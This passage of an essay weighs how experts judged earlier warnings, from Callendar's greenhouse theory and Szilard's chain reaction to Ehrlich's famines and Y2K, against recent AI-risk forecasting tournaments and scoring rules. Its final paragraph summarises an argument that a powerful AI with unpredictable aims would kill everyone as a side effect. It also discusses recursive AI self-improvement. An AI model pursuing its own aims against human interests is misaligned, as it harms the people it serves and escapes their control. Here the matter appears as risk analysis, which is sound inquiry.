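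The rival explanation has held up better than Simpson's physics. Hawkins and Jones think the early warming probably had several causes, including a natural fluctuation and recovery from large volcanic eruptions. According to *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary on Callendar's paper, scientists now think the human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Hawkins explains in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world* (2013) that land temperatures fell slightly until about 1975, very likely because particles from burning fuel were reflecting sunlight. This cooling gave people further reason to doubt the theory. Although Callendar's theory was true, a critic in 1938 would have been right to say that his temperature readings didn't prove it.

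### How later climate projections did

Climate scientists have published warming projections for specific dates since 1970. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 of them with measured temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

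A projection can go wrong because the physics is wrong or because its authors misjudged how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people would emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much warming each projection gave for a given forcing, which is a change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. They scaled the answer to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre:

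warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from a forcing of 1.2 watts per square metre, and the world then warms by 0.4°C from a forcing of 0.8. The projected warming is 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing is the same, equivalent to 1.85°C per doubling of CO₂. The model got the physics right, and the error came from assumptions about what people would do. After correcting for differences in forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

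The score slightly overstates how well the projections did. Three of them come from a single 1988 paper, so they aren't independent tests, and wide error margins make it easier to pass. Several projections from the 1970s got the temperature right because two mistakes cancelled out. They did not account for the time the oceans take to warm up, which exaggerated the projected warming, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which reduced it. Even so, the projections generally did better than a forecast of no change, which Simpson's view would have implied.

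Callendar's own projection is too early to be among the 17. His largest mistake about the future was assuming that emissions would stay constant instead of extrapolating their growth. Emissions grew exponentially, which is the main reason his curves for future carbon dioxide were far too low.

### Energy from the atom

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get useful power from atoms was dreaming. He based this on experiments from the year before, when two physicists in his laboratory had split atomic nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released more energy than the proton had brought in, but nuclei repel protons and nearly all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced.

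Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read a newspaper report of the speech while in London, and its certainty annoyed him. He soon realized that neutrons, which another of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered in 1932, could get round the problem, because they have no electric charge and so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, those two could release four, and the four eight. After about 80 rounds the reaction would have split roughly as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

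Szilard didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His experiments with several elements failed, and for five years Rutherford's followers had no evidence that they were wrong. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and within months physicists showed that the splitting releases more neutrons.

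By 1940 the public had begun to worry. An article by J. Harrington in *Scientific American* that year, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", described fears that uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg writes that the article resembled current arguments about AI so closely that he first checked it wasn't a modern forgery.

Harrington reassured readers with a recent French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. The neutrons that came out were moving too fast to split many other atoms, so the reaction started and then died away. Whether a chain reaction dies away depends on k, the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, each initial split leads to

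1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

splits in total, counting the first. That is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is even slightly above 1, the total has no limit until the material runs out or blows apart. An experiment with k at 0.9 is quite safe, but it gives little reassurance about a different arrangement of the same material.

The French physicists seem to have understood this. Harrington reported their warning that the result might hold only for the conditions of their own experiment, then added that most scientists "agreed that it was very likely true in general". Engineers later changed those conditions by slowing the neutrons with a material called a moderator, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rarer kind of uranium atom. In December 1942 a team in Chicago kept a chain reaction going with graphite as the moderator. For bombs, engineers used nearly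 pure uranium-235 or plutonium, both of which fast neutrons split easily enough.

Sandberg considers Harrington's article an honest account of what was known, since it appeared two years before the Manhattan Project began. But two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had already told the British government in a secret memorandum in March 1940 that a bomb made of separated uranium-235 would work. They thought it would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, but the real amount was tens of kilograms. Readers of *Scientific American* couldn't have known about the memorandum, so they would have found the published evidence more reassuring than they should have.

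The idea of an atomic bomb also sounded like fiction. Since the first years of the century, writers had imagined nuclear reactions that destroyed the world, and Sandberg thinks this made it easy to laugh at people who took the danger seriously. Sceptics who count AI's resemblance to old stories against it are using reasoning that would also have counted against the atomic bomb.

### Which rejections were reasonable?

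| Objection | Kind | Was it reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured a loss of ozone (1974) | General doubt | No. The theory implied that a loss would still be too small to see |
| Volcanoes release far more chlorine (1970s) | Specific flaw | Hardly. Volcanic chlorine dissolves in rain and CFCs don't |
| Winds or the sun caused the Antarctic hole (1986) | Rival explanation | Yes. It took about two years to test |
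| Humans can't affect anything as vast as the climate (1938) | General doubt | No. Callendar had offered a calculation, and this did not answer it |
| Carbon dioxide already absorbs all the heat it can (1929) | Specific flaw | Yes, though by 1938 better data existed |
| The warming before 1938 was natural | Rival explanation | Yes, and largely correct |
| Splitting atoms uses more energy than it yields (1933) | Specific flaw | Yes for protons, but not for every possible method |
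| The chain reaction dies away (1940) | Specific flaw | Yes for that experiment, but not for others |

The general doubts were the weakest objections because they would have been equally persuasive against a true theory or a false one, and they offered nothing to test. Most of the specific objections were reasonable, but the critics who made them claimed too much. Simpson could have said that existing measurements showed no sign of an effect, and Rutherford could have said that no known method would produce power. Both statements would have been true or nearly true.

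Critics who offered a rival account could also be wrong. Simpson explained in detail why carbon dioxide shouldn't matter. Because he said exactly which wavelengths he thought were blocked, other people could measure them and find his mistake. They couldn't have done that if he had said only that the atmosphere was too complicated. Finding the mistake still took more than twenty years, because few people thought the question was worth the trouble.

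We also can't tell from these cases how often experts are wrong to reject a warning, because we selected only warnings that came true. We would need to include warnings that proved wrong to learn whether a specific objection usually means that the danger is unreal.

### When a failure carries over

Simpson, Rutherford and Harrington made a similar mistake. Each had good evidence that something did not happen under certain conditions, and each assumed the same held under conditions nobody had tried. Sandberg gives three conditions for an argument of this type, joined by "or": the circumstances can't be changed, the result extends smoothly to new circumstances, or the impossibility is relevant to the risk. But the third isn't enough by itself, since an obstacle can be highly relevant and still disappear when somebody redesigns the experiment. A critic seems to need the third condition together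 with at least one of the others.

Rutherford failed the first test, because physicists could use neutrons instead of protons. Harrington failed the first two. Simpson's measurements did not extend to the upper atmosphere, and his claims about the lower atmosphere were mostly irrelevant. The ozone forecasters made the same kind of mistake when they assumed they could predict what would happen over Antarctica from reactions between gases. Some negative results do pass. Nobody expects a cleverer design to make a perpetual motion machine work, because energy has been conserved under every condition physicists have tried.

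Sandberg applies the test to the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself, and that any chain reaction of self-improvement will therefore run down, meaning k is below 1. That may be true of a particular model, but companies are looking for the equivalent of a moderator, and they found one kind of improvement when they trained models to reason step by step. He adds that AI may always make things up, but that objection fails his third condition because people make things up too and can still be dangerous.

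In the first test by Kapoor and colleagues, reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. This is a negative result of the same type, and it is good evidence about the agents tested. But developers can change the agents, so a critic who wants to extend the result to 2030 has to rely on the second condition and show that the failure persists as models improve. Repeating the test with each new generation could provide that evidence. If reviewers rejected papers from five successive generations for the same reasons, it would be much harder to argue that the sixth will be different.

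Forecasters also need the second condition. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Anyone who uses them to predict when AI will run a laboratory or outwit a government is assuming that success carries over to conditions where nobody has measured it.

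## Why did experts reject earlier warnings that proved wrong?

The ozone, greenhouse and uranium warnings came true, so they show only how experts responded to warnings that proved right. Critics wrote detailed responses to two other warnings from around 1970, about population and natural resources. One warning proved badly wrong, and people still argue about the other.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In a 1967 article that the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* quotes, he had predicted that the famines would come between 1970 and 1985. He was more careful later in the book, in a passage quoted by the advocacy group American Vision. There he wrote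 that if the pessimists were correct, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's", and that most of the evidence supported the pessimists.

The world had about 3.5 billion people, and at 2% growth a year the population would double in 35 years. Ehrlich did not believe that farmers could keep up. India's monsoon had failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country was living partly on American grain.

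Many experts shared Ehrlich's fear of famine. Those who didn't could point to new short-stemmed varieties of wheat and rice, which gave much larger harvests when farmers used fertiliser. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971. The economist Julian Simon, who had worried about population himself in the 1960s, later gave a fuller rival account. When something becomes scarce, its price rises. The higher price gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less of it and find substitutes, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper wire with glass fibre. Simon expected these efforts to leave most materials cheaper than before. But he published this in 1980, after the worst famines Ehrlich predicted should have happened, so he deserves less credit for foresight than the plant breeders.

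Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere. By 2011 the population had doubled and the grain harvest had more than doubled. Famines killed 1.1 million people in the 2010s, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), which objects to a *New York Times* obituary for calling Ehrlich's predictions "premature". The objection is fair because Ehrlich set a deadline, "certainly by the early 1980's".

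Pielke (2025), in *The Global Population Crisis that Never Was*, calls the story of a narrowly avoided global famine a myth. Ehrlich's defenders might use that story to argue that he was right about the danger and that plant breeders prevented the famine just in time. Even if the story were true, his forecast would still be wrong, because he had written that the deaths would come in spite of any crash programme. The warning also did some harm. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

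A stranger forecast from the same period shows how long a bad extrapolation can look good. In 1960, as DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recounts, researchers put a date on doomsday from overpopulation. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted past population figures with the formula

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

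which becomes infinite late in 2026. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and the true figure was 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, against 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, against 7.8 billion. Like the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model, the formula packs endless doublings into a finite time. It fitted well for 30 years and then failed because birth rates fall as people become richer and better educated, which the formula left out.

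### The bet on metals

In 1980 Simon challenged his opponents to choose any raw materials, and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In 1990 the loser would pay the difference in the basket's inflation-adjusted price. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

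*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed Ehrlich's bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. He would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for his side, yet people often cite his loss as proof that resources are not running out.

The periods overlap, so they amount to only about eleven separate decades, and the last few years of the data include a steep rise in prices. An earlier study of the ten whole decades of the twentieth century found that Simon would have won five, and would also have won a single bet on the whole century. Metal prices in one decade are a poor test of scarcity, since they also depend on recessions, cartels and wars. If, for example, the basket gets cheaper in 40% of decades when resources are plentiful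 and in 25% of decades when they are running short, someone who thought Ehrlich and Simon equally likely to be right should have lowered their confidence in Ehrlich's view from 50% to 38% after the bet. The absence of the famines he predicted was much stronger evidence against his view than the bet.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, and he refused them all. *Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan in Bet On It, uses a 2021 study by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak to describe what would have happened. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 bets and Simon one, and three were too uncertain to call. With data up to recent years, the score was nine to three.

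Simon refused because most of these bets did not measure human welfare. He compared them to betting on the condition of a running track when the question was how fast the athletes would run. He suggested measures such as life expectancy and food supply instead. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and of the measures he named, he would have lost only on skin cancer. Both sides could therefore be right about their chosen measures. They disagreed about whether environmental damage would make human lives worse, and neither list of bets tested that directly.

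### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at MIT led by Donella and Dennis Meadows published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. If growth continued unchanged, they wrote, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. In their "standard run", industry uses up the resources that are cheap to extract and needs more and more capital to extract the rest. Output collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century, and then population does too.

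The book introduced its argument with some arithmetic about growth. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it will last

ln(rs + 1) / r years

*The Limits to Growth* estimated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at the 1970 rate of use, 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year, and 48 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times as large. Since then, miners have dug up more than twice as much copper as the book listed in known reserves, and known reserves are about three times as large as they were. Critics often quote the 21 years as a failed prediction, which is unfair because the book also gave the 48-year figure, and the standard run of its model assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate.

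The Yale economist William Nordhaus made the best-known objection in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), a review of a book by the engineer Jay Forrester, whose model was the direct predecessor of World3. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not drawn any of the model's relationships from actual data. He also objected that the model left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce resources with plentiful ones, and that it had births rising with living standards, although birth rates are lower in rich countries. When he added reasonable versions of these mechanisms, the model no longer produced a collapse.

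The same formula shows how much depends on technical progress. Take the standard run's 250-year supply and let output grow by 4% a year:

| Yearly fall in the resources needed per unit of output | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 years |
| 3% | 125 years |
| 4% | 250 years |
| 4.5% | For ever |

In the last row, total use shrinks by 0.5% a year, so all future use adds up to only 200 years' worth. A forecaster who leaves out technical progress has in effect chosen the first row without defending it. A critic who points this out would still need evidence that technical progress will continue at the last row's rate for as long as output grows to show that the last row is right.

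Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the model. They said the equation for births described what would happen if living standards rose and everything else stayed the same, whereas Nordhaus had compared it with countries that differed in many ways. Their reply was reasonable for that equation, but they didn't supply the missing data.

In 2008, Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with three decades of data and found that the standard run fitted better than two more hopeful scenarios. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that the best fits were now a scenario with twice the resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one in which technology prevents a collapse but growth still stops. People often cite both studies as a vindication of the book.

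Comparisons of the scenarios in The Limits to Growth with later data are weak evidence of a coming collapse. The scenarios follow much the same path until the early twenty-first century, so data from before then would look similar whether or not a collapse was coming. Estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early part is difficult for the same reason. Researchers making the comparisons also had to choose stand-ins for quantities that nobody measures, such as the world's total pollution. By the mid-2020s, industrial output and food per person were still rising, which counts against the standard run. But The Limits to Growth made its main claim about the hundred years to 2072, and it presented its runs as scenarios, not predictions. Nordhaus was right that the model gave little reason to expect a collapse, but whether growth will meet some limit by 2072 is still open.

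### The year 2000 problem

Some warnings can't be judged right or wrong even after the date has passed, because people acted on them. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would read the year as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. One hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results on a Down's syndrome test.

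The quiet night is consistent both with a real danger that repairs averted and with no serious danger at all. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause serious disruption, and that a country that had repaired its computers had a 90% chance of a quiet night if the danger was real and a 99% chance if it wasn't. The quiet night should then lower their estimate only from 50% to 48%.

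Sceptics had a better argument when they pointed out that countries that spent little on repairs, such as Italy and Russia, also came through well. If such countries had a 40% chance of escaping a real danger, their experience would lower the credence that the danger was real to 27%. Defenders of the repairs answered that these countries depended less on computers and often ran software that American companies had already fixed. The stronger that answer is, the closer the 40% should be to 99%, and the less the comparison counts as evidence against the danger.

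Engineers could test the warning more directly by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what happened. Some systems did fail, which confirmed the first step of the forecast before the new year. How far the failures would have spread if nobody had fixed them remains a guess. A forecast of AI catastrophe that applies "unless somebody deliberately slows development" would be similarly hard to check if somebody did slow it.

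### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of cases in which governments ignored early warnings, on subjects such as asbestos and overfishing. For the first, in 2001, it also looked for false alarms and found none that were strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that it listed the year 2000 problem as one to examine later. The second collection, in 2013, had a chapter on the subject, though without that case. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, took 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and sorted them:

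| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Acting would have created another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings.

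The 88 cases can't show how often warnings are wrong, because most came from four works by critics who were collecting examples of needless worry. At most, they show how often such critics are right. The list of supposed false alarms includes ozone loss and global warming. The definition of a false alarm is also strict, since a case counts only if a government regulated the activity and scientists later became confident that it was harmless. The scare about vaccines and autism doesn't count, because no government restricted the vaccine. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network made the same complaint. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review called many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

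Counting only the real risks and the false alarms, 4 out of 32 were false, or 13%. If all the alarms that no government acted on were false too, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or 35%. If the undecided cases also turn out to be harmless, it rises to 47 out of 75, or 63%. The review is therefore evidence that some famous "scares" were justified, but it provides almost no information about what share of warnings are justified.

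In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Every new strain on record had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease seemed to be several times more common among the vaccinated. The government suspended the programme, and the epidemic never came.

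Some people had objected beforehand. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, found only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded a pandemic was very unlikely. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. An American consumer group said everybody was too alarmist. They all look wise now, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

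### When warnings keep failing

In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander argues against ignoring a new warning because earlier ones, such as Ehrlich's, proved wrong. He imagines people who want to try an untested drug. A doctor warns them that it may not be safe, but they take 100 mg and are fine. The doctor warns them against going higher, but they take 250 mg and then 500 mg and are still fine. They call the doctor a fraud, take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction.

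A commenter on Astral Codex Ten put numbers on a similar case. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, and think every day equally likely. As the days go by without it, two probabilities move in opposite directions:

| Days without the event | Chance that it is coming at all | Chance that it comes the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
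| 990 | 50% | 5% |

Suppose a warning says a catastrophe will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, and you start out 99% sure it is right. After 990 quiet days, you should be only about 50% sure, but the next day is 50 times as dangerous as the first was, because the remaining probability is spread over only ten days. Someone who started out 29% sure would be 0.4% sure after 990 days, and would think the next day hardly more dangerous than the first.

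Alexander's rule protects the doctor only because the doctor said "maybe". If the doctor had given each dose a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of three safe doses in a row would have been 86%, so seeing them should barely affect anyone's trust. If the doctor had said 50% each time, that chance would have been 12.5%, and three safe doses would have favored a colleague who had called the drug harmless by a factor of eight. Ehrlich's "certainly" implied a probability above 50%, so a failed forecast counts against him even more. Forecasters who want the protection of "maybe" have to say in advance how likely they think the harm is at each step. Another commenter asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless, which can't be answered unless the doctor has said which doses would be surprising to survive.

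Safe steps can also make the next step safer. One reader thought that practice in stopping the misuse of weaker AI systems would better prepare people for stronger ones. That may be true of dangers that appear gradually, but the drug users learned nothing from taking 500 mg that would help them survive 1,000 mg.

A failed warning should also count mainly against other warnings that use the same reasoning. When Molina and Rowland published their work on CFCs in 1974, the famines Ehrlich had predicted were not happening. It would have been a mistake to dismiss their work for that reason, because Ehrlich was wrong about farming and their work was about chlorine.

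### Did the good critics name a mechanism?

These cases suggest that sceptics may be more likely to be right when they name a mechanism the forecast left out than when they cite only uncertainty. Simon and Nordhaus said what the forecasters had left out, and were largely right. The people who told Callendar that humans couldn't affect anything as vast as the climate, and the DuPont spokesmen who pointed out that nobody had measured a loss of ozone, named no missing mechanism and were wrong.

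The rule fails on a simple count. Of the eight objections to warnings that proved right, six gave a specific flaw or a rival explanation. The objections to warnings that proved false or doubtful look like this:

| Objection | Kind | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity raises prices, and people find substitutes (1980) | Missing mechanism | Yes for food, and so far for metals |
| The model leaves out technical progress and falling birth rates (1973) | Missing mechanism | Yes about the model. The outcome is open |
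| The virus makes volunteers only slightly ill (1976) | Specific flaw | Yes |
| Everybody is being too alarmist (1976) | General doubt | Yes, but without evidence |

Three out of four objections were specific, the same 75% as before. On these figures the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that a critic has named a mechanism shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the critic is right. Simpson, Rutherford and Harrington all named one. Other people can check a specific objection, but it deserves weight only after they have done so.

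Simon's argument seems to differ from Rutherford's in how the mechanism behaves as the danger gets closer. Rutherford described an obstacle that physicists were trying to get round, while Simon described an incentive that grows with the problem. The scarcer copper becomes, the more people earn by finding more or doing without. Simon could also point to more than a century in which this had worked.

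This also suggests that Simon's argument should fail for things that nobody owns or pays for using up. No price rises as the ozone layer thins, for example. Many of the 15 bets he refused were on such things, including carbon dioxide in the air and fish in the open ocean, and Ehrlich's side would have won most of the 15. Nordhaus seems to have seen the difference. Within a few years of attacking Forrester's model, he was working on the economics of carbon dioxide, which later won him a Nobel prize.

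By this test, most claims about what AI can't do resemble Rutherford's, because companies are working to remove the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that failures make organisations more cautious is closer to Simon's, because the caution would grow with the number of failures, at least where people notice them.

But this explanation was fitted to the cases after their outcomes were known, as von Foerster's formula was. The cases are also famous, chosen because they make good stories, and whoever labels an objection "specific" or "general" already knows whether it was right. Twelve objections are also too few. If three out of four had come from a random sample, the real share of specific objections to false warnings could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and six out of eight would give a range of 35% to 97% for warnings that came true. A fair test would start from a complete list,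 such as every warning of large-scale harm in a few leading journals between 1950 and 1990, and have people classify the objections without knowing which warnings came true.

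## Does the record of AI forecasts favour the sceptics?

AI forecasts come closer to a fair test than the famous old warnings, because many forecasters wrote down probabilities before anyone knew the answers. The best-known collection is from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100.

### The tournament

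The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI and other global dangers. They completed four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The institute rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so on such questions the institute rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so the truth is the best guess at what other careful people will say. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is so little evidence to think about. They add that participants in any later tournament could stay close to the first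 one's published medians.

Forecasts varied widely around the median in each group. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from almost zero to 1%. Months of argument had changed few minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 200, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the other group's figure, and few arguments are that strong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from general views about the world that go well beyond AI.

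Nearly all of the doubt behind the superforecasters' low figure concerned what would happen after advanced AI arrived, rather than whether it would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100. If extinction from AI requires AGI, their 0.38% implies roughly a 0.5% chance of extinction once AGI arrives, though medians from separate questions don't divide exactly. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming this century, and changed nothing else, would therefore raise their forecast only to about 0.5%. An early arrival might increase the danger by leaving less time to prepare, but that claim needs its own argument.

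### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
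| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of perhaps two to four. The factor would be about 65 if the results were independent, but all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

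Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the tournament doesn't show that technology always moves faster than people expect. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

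Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal better, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend. The individual results matter most for the objection to extrapolation, because anyone who says that nobody can extrapolate has to explain why a mechanical extrapolation did at least as well as individual experts and superforecasters. It did so partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, which is also why "no change" did well. The longest of these forecasts ran for about three years, so we can infer little from them about forecasts for 2060.

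Later forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd found that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and so had some reason to find others too cautious,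 but the essay also includes errors in Todd's own forecasts, two of which were much too slow.

Sceptics did better on the effects of AI. Most forecasters thought AI would not yet have changed economic growth or employment much, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Suppose that before seeing any results, a listener trusted the two groups equally, and so averaged the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to get a 1.7% chance of extinction. If this record of AI forecasts persuades them to trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters, they should raise their estimate to 2.3%. Even trusting the experts completely would raise it only to 3%.

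The institute's data don't clearly justify even that small change. It found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on any of the long-range risks. This is a weak test, because luck has a large effect on a score from 38 questions and could hide a modest correlation.

### How scoring treats a rare risk

More questions would help less than one might hope, because of how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. The same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't.

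Now take an event with a one-in-a-million chance. When it fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% pays a penalty of only 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic one. In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment about the forecaster who never goes below 1%, the average cost per question is even smaller. The number of forecasts that each person must make before the better one has a 95% chance of coming out ahead is

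N ≈ 2.7 × 2σ² / d²

where d is the average difference between their scores and σ is the typical variation in a single score. For the logarithmic score, d is 0.000025 and σ is 0.5. For the Brier score, they are 0.00000033 and 0.2. This gives about two billion forecasts for the first and two trillion for the second. (Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million and trillion are rounder figures that leave out the constants.)

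They conclude that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. That goes too far, because an examiner could look only at the small probabilities instead of averaging over every question. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and 1% was right each time, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. A record with no disasters could therefore show that the person exaggerates the risk of rare disasters in general, though a defender might still answer that AI is an exception.

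The calculation doesn't give sceptics much support either. Giving 0% to an event with a 1% chance worsens the expected Brier score by exactly as much as giving 1% to an event that can't happen, so an excellent record doesn't show that a superforecaster's 0.38% is high enough. The logarithmic score penalises underestimates more, and the penalty is infinite for giving 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tempts unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range.

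### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

If scores can't settle the last steps of the forecast, pessimists could at least say what we should see before then. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky of never doing this. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't predict what an AI trained by today's methods will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. They conclude that such an AI, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims.

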